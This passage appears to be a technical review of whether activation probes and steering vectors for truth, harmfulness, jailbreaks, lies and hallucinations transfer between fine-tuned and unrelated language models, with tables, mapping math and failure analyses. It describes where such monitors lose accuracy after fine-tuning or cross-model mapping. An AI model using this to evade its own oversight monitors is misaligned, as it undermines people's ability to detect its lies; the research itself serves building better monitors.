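In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied a direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B into two of its descendants, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with Meta's full post-training. They computed the direction as the mean difference between true and false statements in the base model and used it unchanged as a probe in the descendants. They trained on five datasets at a time and tested on a sixth. The copied probe's accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the descendant's own probe. The base model's probe correctly classified 81% of statements about cities in the base model and 96% in the fully post-trained one. Mistral-7B and its descendants gave similar results.

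This is the closest available evidence on truth, but the models were judging statements in the prompt, so it doesn't show that a direction for the model's own lies would still work after post-training. Post-training can change a direction a lot when it targets the behavior concerned. Du and colleagues also computed a refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction to its activations made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Developers also train models to be honest, so post-training might change a direction for deliberate lying more like it changed the refusal direction than the truth direction.

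Tsatsos tested a different property, harmfulness, in more models. He trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use similar alarming words. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model. He also measured the safety direction in both models, from the mean safe request to the mean unsafe one, and computed the angle between the two directions.

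| Base model (AUROC there) | Successor | Angle | Copied probe | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
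| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

By these figures, retention was between 92% and 98%. On requests from another benchmark, the copied probe's AUROC in the successors ranged from 0.015 below to 0.053 above its AUROC in the base model.

The cutoff transferred less well than the ranking. At the default cutoff, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests in the second set on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A probe reused in a descendant model therefore needs its cutoff set again.

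Fine-tuning sometimes harms probe performance more than this. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept them fixed while the models changed. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with small add-on weight matrices did so in 43% to 54%. Across all the updates, the AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

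Duan's and Tsatsos's figures probably conflict less than they appear to. Duan's most stable probe used the same set of requests as Tsatsos's. Duan also tested six fixed layers, including poor ones, while Tsatsos chose layers where the classes separated well. In a smaller check, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but the old direction no longer lined up with it. Neither tested a lie probe.

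The prompt format can also spoil a comparison between a base model and its successor. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within a single model, adding an instruction to judge correctness changed the truth probe's direction, often so much that the probes with and without the instruction had a low cosine similarity. Tsatsos avoided this problem by giving all models the same raw text, without the markers that normally surround a chat message, so his results don't cover chat models as people usually run them.

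### Why the angle misleads

After a 35° turn, the successor's direction is still very similar to the base model's, with a cosine of 0.82. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 90° apart. Rotation doesn't affect Truth Scores, because each model gets its own probes. The turn is therefore compatible with the finding that truth-related structure stays within a lineage. Fine-tuning keeps the base model's axes roughly in place and moves the activations somewhat within them, while separate pretraining gives each model its own axes.

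In the distilled models, the angle also overstates the damage to the probe. If each class's activations were spread equally in every direction, a probe at an angle θ from the best direction would keep a share cos θ of the separation *d′*, or 87% at 30°. Tsatsos found that the copied probes in these models kept 88% to 98%, which is 6 to 16 percentage points more than their angles predict. In the instruction-tuned models, some copied probes kept more than predicted and others kept less.

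Real clouds aren't round, and the two-axis example shows why this matters. If model A is turned by 30° instead of 90°, the copied direction picks up some of the topic and its AUROC falls to 0.75. If the topic values were 0.3 and −0.3 instead of 3 and −3, the same turn would leave the AUROC at 1. A rotation does harm when it brings in something that varies a lot, and we can't tell from the angle alone whether this has happened. The covariance-weighted cosine of Ying and colleagues accounts for this variation.

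Even the measured angle between two directions depends on how the coordinates are scaled. A few coordinates in these models have very large values and can dominate the cosine. Without rescaling, the cosine between the safety directions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled successor ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. He therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, which gave a stable cosine of 0.82.

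His conclusion that the angle is a poor guide needs a qualification, because all eight changes in AUROC on the main test were small (0.027 at most), which left little for the angle to predict. The results show that a probe can still work after a turn of 35°, but not that it would after 60°. He also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt began with "How". Distillation turned most of these about as much as it turned the safety direction.

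Experiments on steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its output, support the same conclusion. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a vector from one dataset changed Gemma-3 12B's behavior on another dataset whose own vector had a different direction. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 did not change behavior.

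The cosine is even less informative between unrelated models. Models A and B in the example encode truth equally well, yet the cosine between their truth directions is 0. A low cosine between a Llama direction and a Mistral direction is to be expected, whether or not the two models represent truth in the same way.

### How to check whether two models share ancestry

The first place to check whether two models share ancestry is the model card, the description that a developer publishes with the weights. It usually names the base model, and following these references back should lead to a model pretrained from scratch. The two models share ancestry if both trace back to the same one.

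Product names don't reliably show which models share starting weights. LLaVA-1.5 descends from Meta's LLaMA2 through Vicuna, while the LLaVA-Med model that Choi and colleagues tested descends from Mistral-7B. The same developer trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on text from the same teacher model, but their starting weights come from Llama and Qwen. Copying a direction depends on the starting weights, not the teacher, although shared training text may make two models similar in other ways.

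The next step is to compare the configuration files, which list the width, the number of layers and heads, and the vocabulary size. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the width or the number of layers, so a difference in either makes direct descent unlikely, though still possible, because developers can prune or widen a model. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to widen a model while preserving what it computes.

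Matching configurations are very weak evidence that two models share the same pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 both have 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a width of 4,096, but Meta and Mistral pretrained them separately. In this case the models can be distinguished by vocabulary size, which is 128,256 tokens for Llama and 32,768 for Mistral.

If the model card is vague or seems wrong, a researcher can subtract one model's attention matrices from the other's and check whether the difference is closer to that of a known parent and child or to that of two unrelated models. Choi and colleagues found values of 0.03 and 1.01 for these two cases, though the scale will vary between architectures. A very small difference is hard to explain without common descent, but a large one is less conclusive because someone could have rotated a descendant's axes, which changes its weights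 but not its answers. Mistaking a rotated descendant for an unrelated model would do little harm here, since a copied direction would fail in it too.

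## Mapping one model's activations onto another's

A direction learned in Llama has to be translated before it can work in an unrelated model such as Qwen. To translate it, researchers fit a linear map to both models' activations on unlabeled text. Probes and steering vectors are converted with different rules, and using the wrong rule can make a good probe useless.

### Choosing texts and pairing tokens

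The texts used to fit the maps can be anything both models can read. Sadeghi and Becker took 6,400 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and used each once in full and once cut off halfway, which gave them 12,800 examples. They set aside another 3,200 texts for tuning.

Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so the fifth token in Llama may not correspond to the fifth in Qwen. The simplest solution is to keep only the activation at the last token of each text. By that point both models have read the whole text, however they split it. But this gives only one pair of activations per text.

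Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, avoided the problem by mapping only between models of different sizes from the same family. These models share a tokenizer, so the researchers could pair activations at every token. For GPT-2 and Pythia, 180,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens gave as many as 92 million pairs. The paper's results are therefore weaker evidence about pairs like Llama and Qwen, where paired data are scarcer and the models are probably less alike.

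A map can only learn from the texts it is fitted on. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make a model reply in another language and mapped them from a larger Gemma 2 model to a smaller one. The German vector worked in 79% of replies, almost as often as the smaller model's own (81%). The Latvian vector never worked, although the smaller model's own worked half the time. Vectors for languages common in web text generally transferred better. Either the map was fitted on too little Latvian, or the two models represent rare languages less similarly.

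Something similar could happen with truth. Wikipedia contains few false sentences, so a map fitted to it may not preserve the difference between true and false. Adding false statements to the text would probably help, and fitting the map would still require no labels.

The format of the texts used to fit a map also matters. Chen and colleagues left out special tokens, such as the markers around a chat message, when they fitted their maps. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly between the chat versions of Gemma 2. They suspect this was because they computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to markers that were missing from the data used to fit the map. A lie probe that reads the token closing the model's turn, as von Klinski and colleagues' probes do, could have the same problem, so it makes sense to include chat-formatted text among the neutral texts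 when transferring one. Sadeghi and Becker gave their models text without chat markers, so their maps may not work on ordinary conversations.

### Matching layers

The probe fixes the source layer, but the researcher has to choose the target layer. Sadeghi and Becker made the usual choice, the layer at the same relative depth. Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated best with that layer's on a small sample of text.

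Both approaches assume that a layer has one counterpart in the other model. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested this on seven chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (three Llama, three Qwen and one Gemma). They fitted a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of the target model from a weighted mix of all the source model's layers. It computes new mixing weights for every prompt, and a small neural network shared by all layers then converts the mix to the target model's axes.

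The maps were fitted on 1,030 conversations and tested on 300 new prompts. A predicted activation passed if its nearest neighbor among the real activations came from the same prompt. The table gives the share that passed.

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Same network, one layer at equal relative depth | 73% | 76% | 69% |
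| Linear regression, one layer at equal relative depth | 54% | 62% | 63% |

The first two methods differ only in how they match layers, so the gain of 9 to 12 percentage points comes from mixing layers. The gain over matching by relative depth was largest between models from different families. The learned weights show that each layer draws on a band of layers at roughly the same depth in the other model. When the two models have different numbers of layers, the band shifts away from equal relative depth around the middle. Maps involving Gemma were less accurate and had less clear bands. The only Gemma model tested had about 2 billion parameters, so this may not be true of the whole family.

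Some spread across layers is likely even if a single layer held all the relevant information. Each layer only adds an update to the activation it receives, so neighboring layers are similar, and averaging them may simply reduce noise. Sudakov and colleagues also found that MATCHA did much worse with only the highest-weighted layer, but they appear to have dropped the other layers after training, which would hurt any network that had learned to use them.

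A map that finds the right prompt may still not preserve truth. When Sudakov and colleagues reused probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions, MATCHA's AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.036 higher than that of the best alternative. MATCHA's map is also nonlinear and changes with the prompt, so the transferred probe is no longer a single direction in the new model. Someone with one linear probe can reasonably start at the same relative depth, try the neighboring layers, and keep the one with the best fit on neutral text. Choosing the layer by its performance on labeled lies would require the target labels that the transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

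### Fitting the map

Let h_A be the source model's activation on some text and h_B the target model's. To move a probe from source to target, one needs the map that runs the other way, from target to source:

h_A ≈ M h_B + b

The matrix M has one row for each number in h_A and one column for each number in h_B, so the two models can have different widths. Ridge regression chooses M and the offset b to minimize

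Σ ‖h_A − M h_B − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the neutral texts and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. To solve it, subtract each model's average activation and stack the results in two tables, X_A and X_B, with one row per text. Then

M = X_AᵀX_B (X_BᵀX_B + αI)⁻¹

and b is the average of h_A minus M times the average of h_B.

Like the covariance correction in the regularized discriminant, the last factor adjusts for how widely the target's activations spread along each axis, and α stops the map from relying on axes where they hardly vary. This matters because each row of M contains several thousand numbers and Sadeghi and Becker had only 12,800 texts to fit them. They chose α by the map's error on the 3,200 held-out texts.

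Ridge regression assumes that one linear relationship holds for all texts. The map it fits can stretch some axes and shrink others, while a Procrustes map can only rotate and reflect. The Procrustes matrix Q, which replaces M, is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition of X_AᵀX_B. Choi and colleagues did the same calculation with probes trained on labeled data. Here it uses only activations on neutral text, so no labels can leak into the map.

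A Procrustes map relies on the strong assumption that the two models' activations form clouds of the same shape that differ only in orientation. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. An overall difference in scale is harmless for a probe because it leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged. Uneven stretching, where one model's activations vary widely along an axis and the other's vary little, is a problem. However, restricting the map to a rotation gives it less freedom to fit noise. If the models differ in width, Q either places the smaller space inside the larger one or drops some of the larger one's dimensions.

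Ridge regression fits the source-to-target and target-to-source maps separately, and the two maps don't undo each other. Suppose each model's activation were a single number with a variance of 1, and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.7. With a negligible ridge penalty, the best prediction in either direction would multiply by 0.7, so a round trip would multiply by 0.49. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by training both maps together and penalizing round trips that didn't return to their starting point. Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map separately, which is simpler and has an exact solution.

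### Checking the fit

The standard check is a map's R² on new texts, which is the share of the variation in one model's activations that the map predicts from the other's. Sadeghi and Becker's maps reached 0.48 to 0.70 on neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.26 on the TruthfulQA texts, so they failed to predict most of the variation in the texts used to test the probe. This doesn't necessarily make the probe fail, because a probe uses only one direction out of thousands, and the map may predict that direction much better or much worse than the average one.

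Another check is to feed a mapped activation into the remaining layers of the other model and measure how well that model predicts the next token. Chen and colleagues did this using prediction loss, where lower is better. GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. When GPT-2 medium continued from the small model's mapped activations, its loss was 3.08. The map preserved nearly all the predictive information in the small model's activations, but it couldn't add information that only the larger model computes. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model's own (2.52 and 2.36), so a linear map can lose a lot of information even between models in the same family.

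### How a probe moves and how a steering vector moves

The rule for a probe follows from substituting the map into the source model's score:

w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·b

The probe in the target is therefore Mᵀw. The constant w·b shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the AUROC.

A steering vector δ is a change to an activation, so it has to go forward, from source to target. Call the forward map N and its offset c. If the source activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped activation moves by

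N(h_A + δ) + c − (N h_A + c) = Nδ

The offset cancels, and the steering vector in the target is Nδ.

When mapped from one model to another, activations and steering vectors change like lengths, while a probe's weights change like prices per unit of length. If the unit changes from meters to centimeters, a length of 1 meter becomes 100 centimeters, but a price of $5 per meter becomes $0.05 per centimeter.

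In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the source-to-target map N = diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first number and halves the second. The reverse map is M = diag(0.5, 2), and the source probe is w = (1, 1). The source activation (1, −3) scores 1 − 3 = −2, and N maps it to (2, −1.5) in the target.

- The probe rule gives Mᵀw = (0.5, 2). The score is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−1.5) = −2, as before.
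- The steering rule gives Nw = (2, 0.5). The score is 2 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 3.25.

The first number is already doubled in the target, so its weight should be halved. The steering rule doubles the weight instead, which turns a "false" into a "true" when the cutoff is zero.

Both rules come from Chen and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect of using the wrong one. Probes they moved into Gemma with the steering rule had a retention between −0.10 and 0.17, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 with the probe rule. The drop was much smaller in Llama and Qwen, probably because Gemma's activations vary enormously along a few axes and the steering rule puts weight on exactly those axes.

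The probe rule and the steering rule agree when the map is a Procrustes map. The reverse of a rotation is its transpose, so if Q maps target to source, Qᵀ maps source to target, and both rules give Qᵀw. In the earlier example of models A and B, the quarter turn sends (1, −3) to (3, 1) and the probe (1, 1) to (−1, 1), and the score is still −3 + 1 = −2. The rules agree even when the models differ in width, because Sadeghi and Becker use the transpose as the reverse map in that case too. But if the models actually differ by a stretch, the rotation fits poorly and both rules give the same wrong direction.

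The probe rule has a simpler interpretation when M comes from ridge regression. Substituting the solution for M gives

Mᵀw = (X_BᵀX_B + αI)⁻¹ X_Bᵀ (X_A w)

The last term, X_A w, is the list of scores that the source probe gives to the neutral texts, minus their average. The formula is an ordinary ridge regression that predicts those scores from the target's activations. To transfer a single probe, one can therefore score the neutral texts with the source probe and train the target probe to reproduce the scores, without fitting the full matrix.

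The regression fits the moved probe to the source probe's scores on ordinary text, where those scores may vary mostly with topic or style. If the moved probe captures only that variation, it will fit the neutral texts well but still fail on lies. Correlating the two probes' scores on new, unlabeled texts that resemble the intended test is therefore a more useful check than R². The regression also tends to reduce the spread of the scores, so the source probe's cutoff won't work for the moved probe even after adding the constant w·b.

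### When a linear map has to exist

So far a linear map has been a convenient assumption, but Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that in one case such a map must exist.

Their theorem concerns the last step of a language model. Let g(x) be the activation just before the output layer on input x, with d numbers, and let L be the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product L g(x) gives a score for every possible next token. A second model has activations g′(x) and an output matrix L′. If

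L′g′(x) = L g(x) for every input x

then there is exactly one invertible matrix T such that g′(x) = T g(x).

The theorem assumes that both models have the same width d, that the activations g(x) span all d dimensions, and that neither output matrix maps a nonzero vector to zero. The last assumption means that L′ has a left inverse, a matrix P with P L′ = I, which recovers the activation from the scores. Multiplying both sides of L′ g′(x) = L g(x) by P gives g′(x) = P L g(x), so T = P L. The same argument with the models exchanged gives a matrix that maps g′(x) back to g(x), so T is invertible.

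Lee and Kondor extend the result to models that agree only on next-token probabilities, and to output layers with a bias, where the map may include an offset. In either case, a linear probe on one model's final activations has an exact counterpart in the other.

No two independently trained models meet these conditions. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 have the same width, but their vocabularies differ, so their scores can't be compared token by token. In an approximate version of the theorem, if two models' scores nearly agree, a linear map approximately converts one model's final activations into the other's, with an error that depends on the output matrix. If that matrix maps some direction to nearly zero, the models can differ a lot along that direction and still produce almost the same scores. This could matter for lie detection because the direction that represents whether a model is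 lying might have little effect on the next token.

The theorem also covers only the final layer, while lie probes usually read layers near the middle. Two models could produce identical scores even if one separates true from false statements at layer 10 and the other at layer 20. Rotating a model's axes produces a second model with the same outputs and keeps every layer linearly related to the original, but two models can have the same outputs without being rotations of each other. Lee and Kondor say that middle layers may have weaker or only approximate versions of the symmetry.

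Llama and Qwen also encode different facts and give different answers to many questions. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out a linear map between such models, so the evidence for mapping lie probes between them has to come from experiments.

### Aligning only what the probes can detect

Two models may differ too much for a map between their full activations to fit well, yet still match on everything a given set of probes measures. Lee and Kondor therefore propose aligning only the part of the activations that the probes can detect, which they call the probe-visible quotient.

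With the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) from the first invented example, changing the third number in an activation never changes the score, and neither does adding (0.8, 0.6, 0), because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The quotient treats activations that differ only in these ways as the same, so with one probe it keeps only the score. With ten probes that measure different things, it keeps ten numbers in place of several thousand.

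Lee and Kondor prove that if two models' probe banks produce the same set of possible scores on every input, the two quotients are the same space in different coordinates. This is close to true by definition, since the quotient keeps only what determines the scores. The result is useful in practice because it shows how little of the two models' activations has to match. The models can also have different widths.

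Lee and Kondor compute the quotient by stacking the source probes as the rows of a matrix and using a singular value decomposition to find the directions the probes respond to. They then use ridge regression on unlabeled paired activations to align the target with these directions. The probes should measure different things, because near-duplicates add almost nothing and make the alignment unstable.

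They compared this with mapping the full activations from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, using a bank of eight probes for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harmful content. For the toxicity probe, which was in the bank, both methods gave an AUROC of 0.938. This is expected from the formula for the moved probe, because a probe's counterpart in the target depends only on that probe's own scores. A privacy-violation probe that wasn't in the bank, and had only about 1% of its direction within the bank's span, had an AUROC of 0.677 through the quotient and 0.929 through the full map.

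Lee and Kondor see the lower figure as an advantage because it shows that the bank doesn't cover the concept. When the full map transfers such a probe well without this warning, they count it as a "silent failure", even though the probe works. Nobody without target labels would know that it works, but a large overlap with the bank doesn't guarantee success either. In another experiment, with a bank of eleven probes, the jailbreak probe reached only 0.669 in Mistral, compared with 0.974 in the source model, even though it was in the bank.

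With a single lie probe, the quotient is that probe's score, and aligning it is the same as the regression on scores described above. A bank is more useful when it has several probes for different kinds of lie. The overlap would then show whether a probe for a new kind of lie measures something the others already cover, but computing the overlap requires labeled examples of the new kind in the source model.

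## How well mapped probes detect falsehood in the second model

A truth probe mapped from one model to an unrelated one separates true from false answers fairly well, but it makes two to three times as many ranking errors as a probe trained on the second model. The best evidence comes from Sadeghi and Becker, who mapped probes between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Two other experiments, one with safety probes and one with a hallucination detector, are consistent with this. None of the three experiments tested whether a mapped probe catches lies.

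### True and false answers in three models

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions and 5,882 ready-made answers, of which 2,585 are true. The researchers computed the probes from the answers to 408 questions and tested them on the answers to the other 409. For comparison, they also built sentiment probes from 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. In the model it was built from, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 for truth and 0.97 to 0.98 for sentiment.

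They then moved each probe into the other two models, using the ridge maps fitted on unlabeled Wikipedia text. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave twelve transfers, and retention was between 81% and 91% in all of them.

The table shows the results for truth. The mapped probe's AUROC follows from the retention formula. The second-to-last column gives the retention with a Procrustes map. The last column gives the retention with a ridge map and the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for a probe.

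| Source → target | Target's own AUROC | Mapped probe's AUROC | Retention | Procrustes map | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.87 | 81% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.96 | 0.88 | 83% | 83% | 74% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.92 | 89% | 89% | 10% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 10% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.96 | 0.92 | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.91 | 89% | 90% | 87% |

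Mapped probes lost the most performance between Llama and Qwen. With only three models, we can't tell whether Gemma did better because it is larger, because of its training data, or by chance. Sentiment probes retained 86% to 91% of their performance.

The transfers did use target labels to choose one constant in the probe formula, λ. Sadeghi and Becker set it to the multiple of the average variance that worked best in the target model. This probably made little difference, because setting λ to the average variance itself was within one standard error of the best choice for truth in all three models.

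### Why the loss looks smaller on one scale than on the other

On the *d′* scale, the mapped probes kept only 65% to 79% of the target probe's performance. *d′* is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread,

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a *d′* of 2 to 0.92, and a *d′* of 3 to 0.98. The first unit of separation therefore adds 0.26 to the AUROC and the third adds only 0.06. If the target's own probe has a *d′* of 3 and the mapped probe a *d′* of 2, the mapped probe has lost a third of the separation, but its retention is still 87%.

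Both scales are correct, and the better one depends on how someone plans to use the probe. AUROC is fine for a probe that ranks answers. But a monitor that must raise very few false alarms needs a cutoff far out in the tail of the scores, where the lost separation matters a lot.

If scores are bell-shaped and the cutoff wrongly flags 1% of true answers, Qwen's own probe would catch about 57% of the false answers, and the probe mapped from Llama would catch about 24%. The mapped probe would therefore miss most of the false answers that Qwen's own probe catches, despite its 81% retention. In the transfer from Gemma to Llama, which has the highest retention for truth, Llama's own probe would catch about 56% and the mapped probe about 36%. These are estimates from the formula, and the real scores may not be bell-shaped.

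### What the two controls show

For truth, the Procrustes map, which is a rotation, did as well as ridge regression. It should have done worse if the models stretched their axes very differently in the parts that matter for truth. It did do worse for sentiment in the two transfers into Gemma, where it kept 57% and 76% and ridge regression kept 86% and 91%. In the other four sentiment transfers, it did slightly better than ridge regression.

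Choi and colleagues had looked for such a rotation between Vicuna and Mistral, but they fitted it to probes that already contained information from labeled data. Here the rotation comes from Wikipedia text alone, so the result is much better evidence that unrelated models encode truth, or something that usually goes with it, in similar ways once their axes are aligned.

The neutral texts can't have caused the wrong rule to fail in transfers into Gemma, because the researchers fitted the maps for the probe rule on the same texts. A researcher who used the wrong rule and tested only Gemma as a target would conclude that truth probes don't transfer at all.

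### Weak points

The maps fit the test texts worse than neutral text. They explained 23% to 47% of the variation in activations on the reviews and even less on the TruthfulQA answers. But a probe could still work well when the map's overall fit was poor. Moving a probe from Qwen to Gemma requires a map that predicts Qwen's activations from Gemma's. That map explained 13% of the variation on TruthfulQA, the lowest figure, yet the probe kept 88% of its above-chance AUROC. Some of the loss in all these transfers may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. Fitting the maps on neutral text in question-and-answer form might reduce that loss.

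The researchers had decided in advance to classify each transfer by how well both a probe and a steering vector work in the target. All twelve probes passed the 80% threshold for strong sharing, but nine of the twelve transfers were "inconclusive", mostly because the steering vector kept between 50% and 80% of its effect, which counts as neither strong nor weak.

More seriously, the twelve results aren't independent. Each model appears in four of the six ordered pairs, so anything unusual about one model affects most of the results. It is safer to treat them as evidence about three pairs of models, all with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

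The result also depends on correcting for the spread of the activations. The plain mean difference, which omits this correction, was a worse probe in every model. In Gemma it barely worked, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment, and after mapping from Gemma into Llama or Qwen, its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.58. For transfers into Gemma, retention is meaningless because Gemma's own AUROC is so close to chance, and retention for sentiment was above 200%.

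The direction seems to have been poor already, before the maps carried it over. Across the twelve transfers, the mean difference's performance in the target had a correlation of 0.98 with its performance in the source, although most of that comes from the contrast between Gemma and the other two models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the mean difference held up better than logistic regression on new tasks, so some researchers will want to use it. In a model like Gemma, they should probably rescale the axes first, as Tsatsos did.

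The source probe's training data and the target's test data both come from TruthfulQA, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mapped probe works on a different dataset. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did little better than chance on other datasets even in its own model, and mapping such a probe into another model is unlikely to improve its performance there. The probes are also specific to the last token. When Sadeghi and Becker scored every token of an answer and kept the highest score, the AUROC for truth fell by 0.05 to 0.10 even without transfer.

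### Questions the model can't answer

The true and false labels in TruthfulQA are the same for every model, but the labels for a third probe depended on each model's own answers. Each model answered 4,000 short factual questions six times each, with "I don't know" as an option, and a question's label was whether at least one of the six answers was correct. The probe's input was the activation just before the model began to answer.

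This probe transferred best. The mapped versions had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for the targets' own probes. Retention was 89% to 96%, and still 82% to 92% on the *d′* scale.

That is encouraging, since a lie detector also needs information about what the target knows. But the models agreed moderately on which questions they could answer, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.65 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Questions about obscure people and films are probably hard for all three models. A probe could therefore transfer to some extent by detecting obscure questions, without picking up anything specific to the target's knowledge. For most of the questions labeled unanswerable, the model also said it didn't know, so the probe may mainly predict that reply.

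### Safety probes from Qwen to Mistral

Lee and Kondor moved five probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B-Instruct using their method, which aligns only what a bank of probes can detect. As a control, they also moved the probes into a network with Qwen's architecture and random weights. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Probe | Qwen (source) | Mistral | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
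| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Content moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

The random network tests whether mapped probes can work without anything the target learned in training, a possibility that the experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma leave open. Even an untrained network's activations depend on the words in the text, so ridge regression might learn to reproduce a probe's scores from those words if it has enough paired examples. Four of the five probes were close to chance in the random network, so this effect explains little of their success in Mistral. The probe for harmful content, however, kept nearly half of its above-chance AUROC.

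Even with this control, the toxicity and sentiment probes may transfer only because Qwen and Mistral both represent word meanings well. A trained model represents vocabulary and topic much better than a random one, and toxicity and sentiment depend heavily on vocabulary.

The jailbreaking probe, which detects prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, failed in Mistral but worked well in a smaller and a larger Qwen model, with AUROCs of 0.932 and 0.926. One possible reason is that Mistral had different safety training. In a separate test, Mistral complied with 74% of harmful prompts and the smaller Qwen model with 40%. If probes for properties that depend on post-training transfer poorly between developers, lie-detection probes may too, because deliberate lying may be one of those properties. But this is only one probe, and the study doesn't test the explanation.

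How well the probes worked in Mistral depended heavily on which Qwen layer they came from. When they came from layer 7 of 28, the five probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.6, whichever of four Mistral layers the researchers used. When they came from the last layer, the average was 0.905 to 0.925. Choosing the Qwen layer this way for a new probe would require labeled examples for the target model.

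These results aren't directly comparable with the ones for truth. The alignment used about 21,000 different texts from the probe datasets, without their labels, so it covered the same kind of text as the test. Collecting unlabeled texts takes little work, so this is reasonable in practice, but it makes the task easier than fitting on Wikipedia does. The table also compares Mistral with the source model rather than with probes trained on Mistral, so it doesn't show retention.

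Lee and Kondor also had Mistral write eight replies to each prompt and used the mapped probes to choose one. The share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 74% to 58%. This at least shows that mapped probes can be useful on text the target model wrote itself.

### A hallucination detector

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested transfer on the target model's own factual errors. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each question. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it scored too low on automatic measures of similarity to the reference answers.

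The LOTUS detector uses a random forest rather than a direction. For each activation coordinate in each of nine layers, it takes the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the answer's tokens. It also takes those percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. It compresses all these values to 896 numbers, and the forest computes a score from them by averaging the predictions of 200 decision trees.

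The compression produces 896 numbers for every model, but it is specific to each model, so the numbers don't correspond from one model to the other. To align them, the researchers ran the source model on answers generated by the target, then used ridge regression to predict the source's 896 numbers from the target's, without using the labels. The table gives the AUROC in the target. Questions in TyDiQA come with a passage that contains the answer.

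| Source → target | Dataset | Trained on the target | Aligned | Not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.637 |
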